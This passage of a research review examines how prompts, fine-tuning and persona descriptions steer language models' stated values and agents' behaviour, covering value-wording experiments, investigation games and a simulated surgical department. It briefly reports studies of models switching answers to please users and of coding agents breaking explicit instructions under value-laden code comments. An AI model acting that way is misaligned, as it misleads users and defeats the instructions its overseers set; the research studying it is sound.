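independent ones. With φ at 0.391, the nine models were worth 2.2, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* points the same way: on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

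The figures from Kohli and from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) concern wrong answers to test questions, so they can't show how many independent tests of steering the ten models provide. That number hardly matters for the direction of the persona effect, since all 100 comparisons between opposed personas agree, but it matters more for finer patterns, which similar training could produce. Zhang and colleagues compared one model, Qwen2.5-32B, before and after instruction tuning. Both versions responded to personas, so that ability probably comes from the original training on text. Under pressure, however, hedonism gained 0.30 in priority in the version before instruction tuning and lost 0.96 in the version after it. Hedonism may therefore have lost priority in all ten models because different companies use similar instruction tuning, though one pair of models is weak evidence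 for this.

All ten models also gave single answers, and agreement on a first answer may not last. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) followed three models through ten-turn conversations about dilemmas such as whether to leave a stable job for a freer but less predictable one, with another model playing the user. They estimated the balance between two opposed values from the tested model's internal activity, using a moderately accurate classifier that they had not checked against human judgments.

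In one condition, the system message favoured self-direction while the user pushed for security. All three models initially favoured self-direction, as they did without steering. Qwen3-14B's score started at 2.10, where 0 is an even balance, and dropped to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 1.13 to 0.40 over the ten turns, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed between 0.55 and 0.83. Steering could fade even when the user supported it. When both the system message and the user favoured power, the smaller Llama model moved towards power for three or four turns, but by the seventh it again favoured universalism, its default.

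## Action-worded, abstract and narrower value descriptions

Abbo and Belpaeme suggested that naming a value helps more when the value is action-oriented, and conformity, which is about restraint, gained little in their experiment. But conformity differs from achievement and self-direction in many other ways, so a test of the suggestion has to keep the value fixed and change only the words that describe it. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) came closest to such a test in *Survey-to-Behavior*, but they changed the models' weights through training, which a prompt doesn't do, so their results are only indirect evidence about prompts.

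### Training a model to care less about a value

Nie and colleagues asked three small open models (Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B) to rate 594 first-person sentences, each expressing a value, from 1 to 6 according to how much they motivate the model's actions. The researchers then picked one of Schwartz's ten values, changed its ratings to 1, left the other ratings unchanged, and fine-tuned the model on the altered questionnaire. They trained a control version the same way on its original ratings.

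The models generalized this to new sentences about the same value. Ratings for the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, depending on the model, while ratings for the other nine values changed by 0.2 to 0.6.

Nie and colleagues also tested whether the models' judgments of people changed, using 2,902 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled each post with its central value and the verdicts that people with a strong and a weak commitment to that value would give. In one post, the writer has recently got out of debt and refuses to lend a friend a large sum. The value is personal security, and someone who cares a lot about it would clear the writer, while someone who cares little would blame them. Two people checked 290 of these labels and found them mostly reasonable, with average marks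 out of 5 of 4.1 for the values and 4.4 for the verdicts.

The models chose between three verdicts (at fault, not at fault and neutral), and the researchers compared the probabilities with those of the control version. They call their measure Probability Gain:

gain = change in the weak-commitment verdict − change in the strong-commitment verdict + 0.5 × change in the third verdict

Suppose that, for the post about the loan, the control version assigns probabilities of 70 per cent to "not at fault", 20 to "at fault" and 10 to "neutral". After training that lowers the ratings for security, the figures are 60, 28 and 12. The gain is 8 + 10 + 1 = 19 percentage points. A point of probability that moves directly from one verdict to its opposite counts twice, so the actual movement is only about half the gain.

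With the original sentences, self-direction, achievement, security, benevolence and universalism had positive gains in all three models. Conformity had a negative gain in all three. Questionnaire ratings for new conformity sentences had fallen by 1.9 to 3.1 points, but the models had not become more lenient towards people who break rules or upset their relatives.

This failure depends partly on how the third verdict is scored. In a stricter version of the measure, that verdict adds nothing to the score, and Falcon3's gain for conformity becomes 1.69 instead of −3.58. Together, the two figures imply that the third verdict lost about 10.5 points of probability, with 6.1 going to the weak-commitment verdict and 4.4 to the strong-commitment one, so Falcon3 had mainly become more decisive. On the stricter measure, Qwen3's gain is close to zero, at −0.60, and only Llama's stays clearly negative,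 at −2.70.

### Conformity as something one does

Nie and colleagues looked for an explanation in the wording of the sentences. They listed action words, such as "choose", "pursue" and "improve", and constraint words, such as "obey", "adhere" and "maintain". A constraint word appears in 74.5 per cent of the conformity sentences and an action word in 20 per cent. Outside the conservation values (security, conformity and tradition), at least half of the sentences contain an action word and fewer than a fifth contain a constraint word.

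They then had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity sentences as things the speaker does, chooses or works at. For self-direction, benevolence and universalism, which already had positive gains, GPT-4o did the reverse. The paper calls these reversed sentences constraint-oriented, but the researchers told GPT-4o to use static wording like "X is important to me", which removes the action without necessarily adding restraint. For example, "Establishing my own goals in education motivates me to excel in my studies" became "Clear personal goals in education are important for maintaining motivation in my studies."

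The table gives the Probability Gain with the original sentences and then with the rewritten ones.

| Value and rewrite | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity, reworded as action | −3.58 → 3.55 | −2.39 → 2.81 | −3.04 → 2.03 |
| Benevolence, reworded as constraint | 3.48 → −0.57 | 9.04 → 1.32 | 13.98 → 10.36 |
| Universalism, reworded as constraint | 3.62 → −0.22 | 8.17 → 2.16 | 14.55 → −11.76 |

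Self-direction also fell in all three models, from 8.72 to 0.33 in Qwen3. All twelve changes were therefore in the predicted direction, and the evidence is statistically strong for all but conformity in Qwen3, where it is weaker. Such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, so this is the best evidence that the wording of a value description matters separately from the value.

The effect on conformity is small, though. Falcon3's improvement of 7.13 corresponds to about 3.6 points of probability moving from one verdict to the other. Even after the rewrite, conformity gains only 2 to 3.6 points, while self-direction gains 8.7 to 25.6 with its original sentences. Wording was therefore probably not the only obstacle for conformity.

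Security doesn't fit the explanation very well either. It belongs to the conservation group, whose sentences contain few action words overall, although Nie and colleagues give no separate count for security. Yet its gains were 10.6 in Falcon3, 12.4 in Llama and 60.7 in Qwen3, and the Qwen3 gain was the largest in the experiment.

Qwen3's gain for universalism with static sentences was −11.76, which means that training it to rate universalism low made its verdicts more like those of people who care a great deal about universalism. If static sentences had only trained the model less effectively, the gain should have shrunk towards zero, as it did in Falcon3 and Llama. The training may have made Qwen3 harsher or milder towards everybody, which would count as a gain or a loss depending on which verdict the labels favour. The control version can't rule this out, because it wasn't trained to give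 low ratings. Scoring each trained model on posts about the other nine values would help test this.

### How far the result applies to prompts

Nie and colleagues tested the rewrites only while training models to care less about a value, whereas a developer who names a value usually wants the model to care more. They did train models to care more using the original sentences, setting the target value's ratings to 6. Verdicts then moved the intended way by an average of only 0.6 in Falcon3, 3.6 in Llama and 2.1 in Qwen3, compared with 5.0, 10.5 and 18.3 for the downward training. The models had rated most values highly from the start, so the ratings had little room to rise. Conformity barely moved in any of the models.

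The effect also depends a great deal on the method. Nie and colleagues used the same survey sentences in preference training, which teaches a model to favour one text of a pair over the other, and in activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it answers. The average gains from these methods were between −3.5 and 1.2. Since the same sentences had a clear effect through one method and almost none through these two, a finding about their wording may not carry over to a fourth method, putting a sentence in the prompt.

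### Whether the rewritten sentences still describe the same value

GPT-4o had instructions to keep the value, the positive tone and the everyday meaning of each sentence. Nie and colleagues don't report having people check whether it succeeded, and the self-direction pair above gives some reason to doubt that it did. Removing the action from "establishing my own goals" also removed the idea of choosing for oneself, which is what made the sentence about self-direction. A teacher could set the "clear personal goals" in the rewritten sentence, and someone who mainly values achievement might agree with it just as readily.

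For conformity, the difficulty is built into the task. Schwartz defines it as restraint, and the instructions told GPT-4o to prefer concrete behaviour over "restraint, deference, compliance". One of the original sentences says of volunteering that "it is crucial to adhere to the organization's protocols". A faithful rewrite might be "I plan my volunteering shifts around the organisation's protocols". A looser one, "I help my organisation run smoothly", would be closer to benevolence, which had positive gains in all three models already. If GPT-4o wrote many sentences of the looser kind, conformity's improvement would partly be the effect of training on a different value. (Both of these rewrites are invented.)

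The word lists have a similar weakness. The constraint list includes "tradition", "security", "safety", "rules" and "polite", and the action list includes "creative", "success", "helping" and "enjoy". These words reflect which value a sentence is about as much as how it is phrased. A sentence such as "I work every day to improve safety in my street" would count as both constraint and action. The percentages therefore probably overstate the contrast between conservation values and the rest.

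This is also not a comparison between concrete and abstract language, because the instructions for the original sentences already asked for specific actions, habits or decisions in everyday life and warned against abstract phrasing. The conformity sentence about volunteering has a setting and describes a recognisable practice, but it lacks a speaker who does something.

### Definitions tied to observable behaviour

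*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* compares two kinds of value definitions in prompts. GPT-4o-mini read 50 requests for advice and stated, for each of Schwartz's ten values, whether advice to the user should encourage it, discourage it or stay neutral. Six prompts used textbook definitions of the values, and six used definitions tied to observable behaviour, with phrases such as "the advice reflects". Each set of six combined three descriptions of the model's role with two answer scales.

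Agreement is the share of prompts that produce the most common answer. If five of the six prompts lead GPT-4o-mini to encourage security for the user with the start-up offer, and the sixth leads it to stay neutral, agreement is 5/6, or 0.83. Over all requests and values, agreement was 0.922 with the textbook definitions and 0.975 with the behavioural ones, so disagreement fell from 7.8 to 2.5 per cent. Changing the description of the model's role made much less difference, with agreement between 0.924 and 0.935.

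Behavioural definitions thus made the stated values less sensitive to the rest of the prompt. This greater consistency across wordings doesn't show that the model expressed the values more often or that its answers were right. A definition that led the model to encourage every value in every case would score a perfect 1. The behavioural definitions could create such a bias because they contain phrases like "I recommend/encourage the user", and "encourage" is also one of the possible answers. Because of this concern, the researchers went back to the textbook definitions for the rest of their work.

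That work shows that a model's statements about which values its advice should encourage can be stable yet reveal little about the advice it writes. It used 4,941 requests for advice, rewritten so that none mentions a value by name. Models stated which values the advice should encourage and, separately, wrote the advice. A judge model then determined which values the advice favoured or opposed. The score is F1 averaged over three labels (favoured, opposed and neutral), and a value that the advice leaves out counts as neutral.

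| Model | Advice written directly | Advice written after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

In three of the four models, the match was slightly worse when the model reasoned first. In GPT-4o, stimulation, power and achievement often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice. Security and universalism were more likely to carry over from the reasoning to the advice.

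The scores are above chance but low, partly because of how the test works. A model can endorse six values in a questionnaire, but a short piece of advice has room for two or three. The judge was also instructed to count a value only if the recommendation would change without it. On a second measure, the average distance between GPT-4o's statements and its direct advice was 0.1685, where 1 would mean all ten values were reversed. That is equivalent to three or four of the ten values being one step off, for example because the model endorsed a value and then didn't mention it. Such an omission is a milder failure than advice that contradicts a stated value.

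None of these prompts told the models to follow one particular value. None of the advice came from prompts with behavioural definitions, so it is still unclear whether such definitions would bring advice closer to stated values. Other attempts to improve the instructions helped little. An automatic search for a better-worded prompt, run on GPT-4o-mini, reduced the match for direct advice from 0.43 to 0.38 and did not change the match for advice written after reasoning.

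Correcting the advice afterwards worked better. A second process compared GPT-4o's reply with the values it had stated and rewrote the reply where they differed. Two rounds of this raised the match from 0.45 to 0.58, whereas correcting the reasoning and then generating new advice left it at 0.44. The correction process used the same judge as the final scoring, which gave it an advantage. But people who compared the replies without knowing which had been corrected also judged the corrected one closer to the stated values in about two thirds of the cases where they had a preference.

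### Two narrow descriptions instead of one broad one

An action-worded sentence is often more specific than an abstract one, so specificity needs to be tested separately. Kim and colleagues provide a small test. Their main prompts define a value without naming it, so the test compares descriptions rather than names. Their definition of benevolence concerns the welfare of people with whom one is in frequent contact.

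Many of the sample texts used in place of definitions describe acts. "Rescuing people from concentration camps" stands for strong benevolence, and a remark about not helping an old lady up stands for its rejection. Replacing the abstract definitions with these texts reduced the models' largest shifts. The comparison isn't clean, because the model also has to infer the value from the texts, but it does show that mentioning actions can't make up for everything else in a prompt.

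For four values, Kim and colleagues replaced each value's definition with the definitions of two related values. For example, they replaced the definition of conformity with those of following rules and avoiding offence to other people. The table shows how strongly the answers then expressed the original value, on the study's scale from −10 to 10. Lower scores are better when the prompt tells the model to reject the value, and higher scores are better when it tells the model to hold it.

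| Value | The two replacements | Rejecting: one definition | Rejecting: two definitions | Holding: one definition | Holding: two definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Caring, dependability | −3.3 | −3.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Conformity | Rules, interpersonal conformity | 4.7 | −1.7 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Face | Power, security | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Humility | Conformity, benevolence | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 5.9 |

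Models told to reject conformity as a whole still expressed it at 4.7, but at −1.7 when told to reject its two parts. The gap between telling models to reject the value and telling them to hold it grew from 2.4 points to 9.2. Conformity's reputation as a value that prompts can't change may therefore come partly from its definition. Conformity is a form of holding back, so rejecting it means refusing to hold back, which is close to a double negative. "You reject following rules" is easier to act on. This explanation is a guess, and the effect could also come from repetition, since the prompt with two definitions states twice what to reject.

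Only the first two rows are about narrower descriptions. Caring and dependability are parts of benevolence in the nineteen-value version of Schwartz's theory, and the two kinds of conformity are parts of conformity. Face, which means concern for one's public image, lies between power and security on the circle, and humility lies between conformity and benevolence. Neither is made up of its neighbors. A kind person who follows the rules need not be modest, so unsurprisingly the replacement steered humility less well in both directions. For face, the replacement helped with rejection and made no difference otherwise.

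The last two columns are the most relevant to a developer who wants a model to show more of a value, and the differences there are small. Splitting up benevolence added 0.2 points and splitting up conformity added 0.4. Kim and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages, and four values are too few to support a general rule.

Describing more than one value can weaken the effect of some of them. When Kim and colleagues steered models towards two similar values at once, the effects roughly added up, but with opposed values the models tended to favour one at the expense of the other. With five values at different strengths, the one that the prompt described as strongly held largely determined the answer. In two models that read a description of benevolence once, the effect also faded over the next hundred questions. Their answers gradually drifted back towards neutral, slightly faster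 when the description had told them to reject the value.

### Action wording, detail or closeness to the test

Nearly all the posts that Nie and colleagues used are about something a person did. A sentence about doing something resembles these posts more than a sentence about what is important does. Their rewrites may therefore have worked by making the training material more like the test. If so, a test about feelings or opinions would not show the same advantage.

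Their second test supports this reading. They had the trained models play MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games in which the player picks from a list of actions. Training a model to give less weight to achievement lowered its game score in all three cases. Training it to give less weight to power had no consistent effect on the games' measure of power-seeking, which stayed the same for Qwen3, rose for Llama and fell slightly for Falcon3. Nie and colleagues point out that their power sentences are mostly about legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, whereas the games record attempts to seize power and the harm these cause. Achievement, by contrast, appears almost word for word in the games' instructions, which tell the player to complete target achievements and collect as many points as possible.

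Kim and colleagues found less evidence of this in prompting. Their prompts shifted answers by similar amounts whether a question's subject was close to the target value or far from it. Apparently the models could bring a value into an unrelated answer. But their judge ranks whole answers, including the reasons, and a reason is easier to change than a decision. In one of their published examples, the model chooses between donating to charity and buying a personal luxury. Qwen3-32B, instructed to strongly reject the well-being of the people close to it, donated the money and explained that this went against those people's interests. The instructions hadn't mentioned strangers, so the donation didn't contradict them.

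Action wording, detail and closeness are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. Each of the following invented descriptions of security could go in a prompt before the question about the start-up offer.

| Kind of description | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Static | A secure income is important to me. |
| Restraint | I avoid risks with my income. |
| Action | I protect my income. |
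| Detailed action | I put part of my pay into savings every month and read contracts twice. |
| Close to the question | I turn down jobs at firms that may soon run out of money. |

A model asked to make the first sentence more active could produce any of the last three. The fifth will almost certainly lead to cautious advice, because it nearly states the answer. But it will be of little use if the next user asks whether to walk home alone at night, and a plain statement that safety matters would probably help more. A developer who can't foresee users' questions can't make every description fit them closely.

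To separate the three explanations, an experimenter would need several sentences of each kind, of about the same length, in prompts that ask for more of the value and in prompts that ask for less. Readers who didn't know the intended value would have to name it from each sentence, so that the experimenter could discard rewrites that no longer expressed it. Some test questions would also need to resemble none of the descriptions. If "I protect my income" still produced more cautious answers to those questions than "A secure income is important to me", the action wording would be the most likely reason.

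## Personality descriptions given to agents that act over many steps

A language model working as an agent chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again, often dozens of times. A description at the start of its prompt then competes with everything else the model reads. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) tested how well personality descriptions keep their effect when the story around a task changes but the available choices stay the same. The descriptions concern ways of thinking and learning, not values, but the experiment bears on whether words work better when they match what the model can do, a question that the rewordings of value descriptions left open.

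### One investigation told as three stories

The researchers built three text games. In one, a student on a tropical research island looks for the cause of a disease outbreak. In another, a support engineer traces a computer fault, and in the third, a detective investigates a diamond theft in a mansion. Each game has four stages and six locations. In all three, the agent can read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move to another location. It can use each source only once per stage. After each stage, the game clears everything from the agent's context except its latest answer.

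Agents in all three games received the same ten personality descriptions, each about 80 words long. One describes someone who learns through conversation, another someone who reads carefully and checks facts, and a third someone who skims the details and looks for the big picture. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B each played seven versions of every game three times with each description, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

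Wang and colleagues left out direct orders such as "always read before talking", because an agent that obeyed one would behave the same way in every game, which would reveal little about the story's influence. They also argue that developers usually assign traits and expect the behaviour to follow.

The table shows how GPT-4o divided its actions, averaged over the ten descriptions. The last column is the remainder after the three published shares.

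| Story | Read | Talk | Test | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | 24% | 29% | 6% | 41% |
| Computer fault | 58% | 6% | 7% | 29% |
| Diamond theft | 39% | 18% | 19% | 24% |

The other two models followed the same pattern, with most talking in the disease game, most reading in the computer game and most testing in the detective game. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the total variation in reading, talking and testing as the personality did. Personality explained more than the story in only one case, moving in Llama, where it explained 25 per cent of the variation and the story 21 per cent. A classifier given 16 measures of behaviour identified the story at least 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. It identified the personality only 25 to 41 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

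Within a single game, the descriptions still explained as much as 64 per cent of the variation, and success rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the personality.

Behavior that changes with the story isn't necessarily a fault, since a sensible person also behaves differently in a clinic and in a server room. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) makes this point about chatbots whose assigned personality shows differently across settings. *Stick to your Role!* (2024), which tested Schwartz values in 21 models, sets a stricter standard, under which the values a model expresses should change with its persona but not with an unrelated conversation topic.

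To test whether the agents were adapting sensibly, Wang and colleagues correlated each story's favoured action with success. Reading in the computer game correlated with success in all three models, at about 0.34. Talking in the disease game correlated with failure in GPT-4o (−0.29) but with success in Llama (0.18), and testing in the detective game correlated with failure in two models. They conclude that these habits are not a strategy and more often than not hurt performance. The evidence is more mixed, because of the nine correlations, four were clearly positive and three clearly negative. An agent that is already stuck may talk more, so a negative correlation doesn't prove that talking caused the failure.

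### When the words match an available action

To see which personalities survive a change of story, the researchers compared each one with the others in the same game:

z = (b − μ) / σ

Here b is a personality's average on one measure of behaviour, and μ and σ are the mean and spread of that measure within the game. Each personality has 16 such scores per game. The researchers correlated the scores for each pair of games and averaged the three correlations. A result of 1 means that a personality differs from the rest in the same way in all three games.

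The personality that "prefers learning through conversation" had the highest average over the three models, 0.44. Talking is one of the four actions, so the agent has an obvious way to follow the description. With GPT-4o, this personality talked more than the average personality in all three games, by 0.31, 0.88 and 0.72 standard deviations. The big-picture personality averaged −0.13. An interest in "overall concepts and patterns" doesn't imply reading, talking or testing in particular, and this personality's behavior differed from the others' in different ways from game to game.

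Even the sociable personality transferred only relative to other agents in the same setting. Agents talked so little overall in the computer game that a sociable engineer there could easily talk less than an ordinary student on the island. The result also depended on the model. The sociable personality scored 0.80 in Llama, 0.22 in GPT-4o and 0.29 in GPT-OSS. Randomly shuffling the personality labels gives a score above 0.33 one time in twenty, so only Llama's score is clearly above chance.

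A classifier trained to recognise the ten personalities in one game was right only 10.4 per cent of the time in another, probably because of the same shift in overall levels. When trained on the computer game, it labelled 97 per cent of the sessions in the disease game as the sociable personality, apparently because nearly every agent talks more there. Its failure doesn't mean that the descriptions had no effect in the new game.

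Wang and colleagues then rewrote the sociable description for GPT-4o without its action words. For example, "conversation and discussion" became "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". The consistency score fell from 0.22 to 0.01, which they report as a 95 per cent drop, though 0.22 was already within the range of chance. The new wording is also jargon, so it may have obscured the meaning as well as removing the action words. "Enjoys working with other people" would have been abstract but clear. A second test used a personality that examines every source once, and its score fell from 0.86 to 0.37. This supports the same conclusion, but the same personality scored about zero in the main experiment with the same model, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

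Action words alone are not enough for a high rank. The description of the personality that covers every source contains four, but they point to all the actions equally, and that personality ranked ninth out of ten. The quick, intuitive personality ranked second, although its description contains no action words.

The researchers later ordered GPT-4o to devote at least 60 per cent of its actions to reading, to talking or to testing. The share of the ordered action rose in eight of nine cases, but it still differed between games by 17 to 27 percentage points, compared with 13 to 33 without an order. The order to test had no effect in the detective game, where testing stayed at slightly under a fifth of all actions. The paper's explanation is that the story had already pushed testing to its limit. But testing was still far below 60 per cent, so the game may have offered too few tests, because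 each can be used only once.

An explicit instruction can therefore change behaviour in the intended direction while the context still determines much of the outcome. How much the context matters in other kinds of work is uncertain, because all the games are investigations and none of the three models is recent.

### A surgical department with a changeable chair

Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, varied the personality description while keeping the story the same. They simulated a spine surgery department with seven agents, most of them running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agents discussed 20 published cases in which wear in the neck was compressing the spinal cord. A resident, a radiologist and other specialists presented each case and its risks, and a deputy and a rehabilitation physician debated the options. A chair then decided whether to operate now, order more tests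 first, choose treatment without surgery, postpone, or ask for another round of discussion.

The researchers generated the specialists' opening statements once and replayed them in every run. Only the prompts of the chair and the deputy changed. The chair had either no persona or a consultative, autocratic or avoidant one. Each persona had two versions, one that gave rules of conduct, such as rejecting objections briskly, and one that only described character traits.

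This design separates two kinds of error. Noise is disagreement between repeated runs of the same case. Bias, in this paper, is a systematic shift from the decisions the chair makes without a persona. The table gives the results for personas written as rules, with three runs per case.

| | No persona | Consultative | Autocratic | Avoidant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions to operate now | 57% | 52% | 93% | 2% |
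| Surgery now or planned for later | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Cases in which all three runs agree | 50% | 40% | 85% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 25% | 25% | 81% | 86% |

The autocratic persona raised the share of decisions to operate immediately by 37 percentage points, and the avoidant persona lowered it by 55. Both mainly changed the timing, since nearly all the decisions still led to surgery. Agreement also rose from half of the cases to 85 or 90 per cent with these personas, which made the department look much more reliable.

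Most of that agreement follows from the shift itself. If a chair makes decision k in a share pₖ of its runs, three runs drawn at random from those shares will all agree with probability

Σ pₖ³

For the autocratic chair, the agreement expected by chance is 0.933³ + 0.067³, or about 0.81. Its actual agreement was only four points higher, whereas the chair without a persona exceeded its own chance level by 25 points. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.31 without a persona, 0.20 for the autocratic chair and 0.31 for the avoidant one. With 20 cases, these figures are too imprecise to rule out a moderate change in either direction, but they give no sign that the personas made the chair better at telling one patient from another.

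One patient was a 75-year-old man who had difficulty walking. His scans showed pressure on the spinal cord and signs of excess fluid in the brain, either of which can affect walking. Without a persona, the chair reached three different decisions in three runs. With the autocratic persona, it chose neck surgery every time and never mentioned the fluid. The man's real surgeons also operated on his neck, but his walking kept getting worse over the following year, and they later placed a shunt to drain the fluid.

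Bai and colleagues did not grade the decisions, so they have not shown that either persona made them worse on average. But their case-by-case results show that consistent decisions are not necessarily good ones. In 16 of the 20 cases, the autocratic chair chose to operate immediately in all three runs, and the avoidant chair never did. If one of these choices was better for the patient, then one chair made the worse choice every time. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a task with known answers, asking models five times which emoji belonged to a tweet. GPT-4o repeated its most frequent answer at a rate 39 percentage points higher than its accuracy, and the gap for DeepSeek-V3 was 53 points.

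### What the traits reproduced and what needed rules

Character traits alone produced 57 per cent of the autocratic persona's effect on the decision to operate now, and 76 per cent of the avoidant persona's. The trait descriptions did not mention surgery, tests or the patient's family. One trait given to the autocratic chair, for example, was self-esteem that depended on "being the authority who is right".

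| Persona and behaviour | No persona | Rules | Traits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic: operates now | 57% | 93% | 77.5% |
| Autocratic: warning signs left unaddressed | 50% | 72% | 50% |
| Autocratic: plan includes a fallback | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoidant: operates now | 57% | 2% | 15% |
| Avoidant: tests ordered per run | 2.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Avoidant: involves the family in the decision | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

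The traits changed how soon the chair committed itself and how much it checked. They didn't make it ignore warning signs, drop the fallback plan or hand the decision to the family, although the avoidant description mentioned a wish to spread responsibility "across as many people as possible". Bai and colleagues point out that each of these behaviours would break a norm of good clinical practice, and that safety training may discourage such breaches. Another possible reason is that the rules named some of these actions outright, which would fit the results from the investigation games.

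Rules did not always work either. The avoidant chair had a rule to prefer treatment without surgery, but it chose that in only 3 per cent of runs and ordered more tests in 95 per cent. The consultative chair had to revise its plan when an objection had merit, yet it chose surgery about as often as the chair without a persona.

The two strong effects kept their direction when the researchers reworded the rules and when they switched the chair and deputy to GPT-5.6 Terra. These checks used ten cases with one run each. Because the deputy's prompt always changed together with the chair's, the effects can't be attributed to the chair alone.

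### From thinking styles to values

The avoidant chair's rules come close to naming a value, since they begin with the principle "safety first". But that principle doesn't determine whether to operate on a compressed spinal cord, because operating and waiting both carry risks. A value's name often leaves the choice of action open in this way. For example, "security" fits none of the four actions in the investigation games better than the others, so the effect of naming it would probably carry over from story to story as poorly as the effect of the big-picture personality did. Naming a value should work better where each option clearly stands for one, as in the dilemma of the athlete whose rival collapses.

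*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested values directly by giving agents 4,335 practical tasks in which two values conflict but neither is named. A judge model scored the agents' actions during each task. The researchers ran three models in several harnesses, the software that supplies an agent with tools and instructions. Changing only the harness shifted the value scores about as much as switching to another company's model. Conformity rose from seventh to second in Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranking of Schwartz's ten values when the researchers moved the model from a basic harness to one called OpenClaw.

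The researchers also told each model to follow a new order of priority among five moral values, including care, fairness and loyalty. With this order in the prompt, an average of 1.3 of the five values ended up at the intended rank, compared with the one expected from a random order. Supplying the order as a "skill", a package of instructions built into the harness, raised the average to 3.7, but that figure uses the best harness for each model. For the seven combinations of model and harness tested with both methods, the averages calculated from the published rankings were 1.0 for the prompt and 2.7 for the skill.

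Kimi K2.5 was told to put security last among Schwartz's values, but security ranked in the top three in all seven of its steered conditions. Each value appears in only about 26 tasks on average, so single rankings are unreliable. This test is also harder than naming one value, because the agent has to put all the values in the right order.

Other work suggests that clearer wording helps some agents follow instructions, but that pressure from their environment can still lead them to break those instructions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) compared two versions of a system message and found that stating a budget rule explicitly kept GPT-5-Mini on its assigned goal, while most other models changed little. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) found that some coding agents increasingly broke explicit instructions when comments in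 the code appealed to privacy or security.

A similar trade of noise for bias occurs with values. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, had GPT-4o-mini imitate real users of Yelp, Reddit and Foursquare, and estimated Schwartz's values from its output. When the prompt included the least psychological reasoning, the simulated users' values varied 7 per cent more than the real users' values. With the most reasoning, they varied 41 per cent less, and their averages moved towards the extremes. The extra reasoning raised accuracy in predicting review ratings from 36 to 42 per cent, but lowered accuracy in predicting sentiment in conversations from 38 to 31 per cent.

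## Named traits and values in questionnaires and in behaviour

When a prompt and a questionnaire item share words, as with some of the value anchors, a model can rate the item highly just by matching those words. Such a rating is poor evidence of what the model would advise about the start-up offer. A harder test is to name the trait or value in the prompt and measure a choice that the name doesn't describe.

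Agents' personalities transferred poorly from one task story to another, and GPT-4o's stated values matched its advice only moderately well. But neither experiment named a trait in the prompt and then compared questionnaire answers with behaviour under that same prompt.

### Agreeable characters and disciplined ones

*The Personality Illusion* made that comparison with two personality traits in twelve instruction-tuned models, from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to larger models such as Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers took three prompt formats from earlier work. One begins "You are a character who is", another asks for answers that match a description, and the third tells the model to adopt an identity. Each contains three adjectives, such as "agreeable, supportive, compassionate" for agreeableness or "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented" for self-regulation,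 so only agreeableness is named in the prompt.

Each trait had a questionnaire and a task. The agreeableness task measured sycophancy. The model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user who preferred the opposite answer, and the researchers recorded whether the model switched. The self-regulation task was a card game that psychologists use to measure risk-taking. The model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, while a bad card loses points and ends the game. In people, higher agreeableness is associated with more sycophancy, and higher self-regulation with less risk-taking.

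The analysis works backwards, from a score to the prompt that produced it:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βz + controls

Here p is the probability that the model had the persona in its prompt, and z is its score in standard deviations. A large β means the score strongly predicts whether the persona was in the prompt. The ranges below cover the three formats.

| Trait | β for the questionnaire score | β for the task |
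|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 |

A score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that the persona was present by about 55 when β is 4, and by 1.4 when β is 0.32. The effect on sycophancy was statistically clear in at least one format and absent in others, and the effect on risk-taking was not clear in any format.

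The personas clearly affected the questionnaires and hardly affected the tasks, but these figures don't measure how much the behaviour changed. A large β can partly reflect how little a model's ratings vary, as with the test statistics of Hyland and colleagues. The questionnaire analysis also used six trait scores at once, while the task analysis used one result. The figures therefore don't show that the personas affected questionnaires ten times as much as actions.

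Shared wording probably explains some of this. The self-regulation personas raised conscientiousness even more than self-regulation, with a β of 4.2 to 4.8. Those prompts included the adjectives "disciplined" and "organized", which are standard descriptions of a conscientious person. The ratings apparently matched the words in the prompt more closely than the trait the researchers intended.

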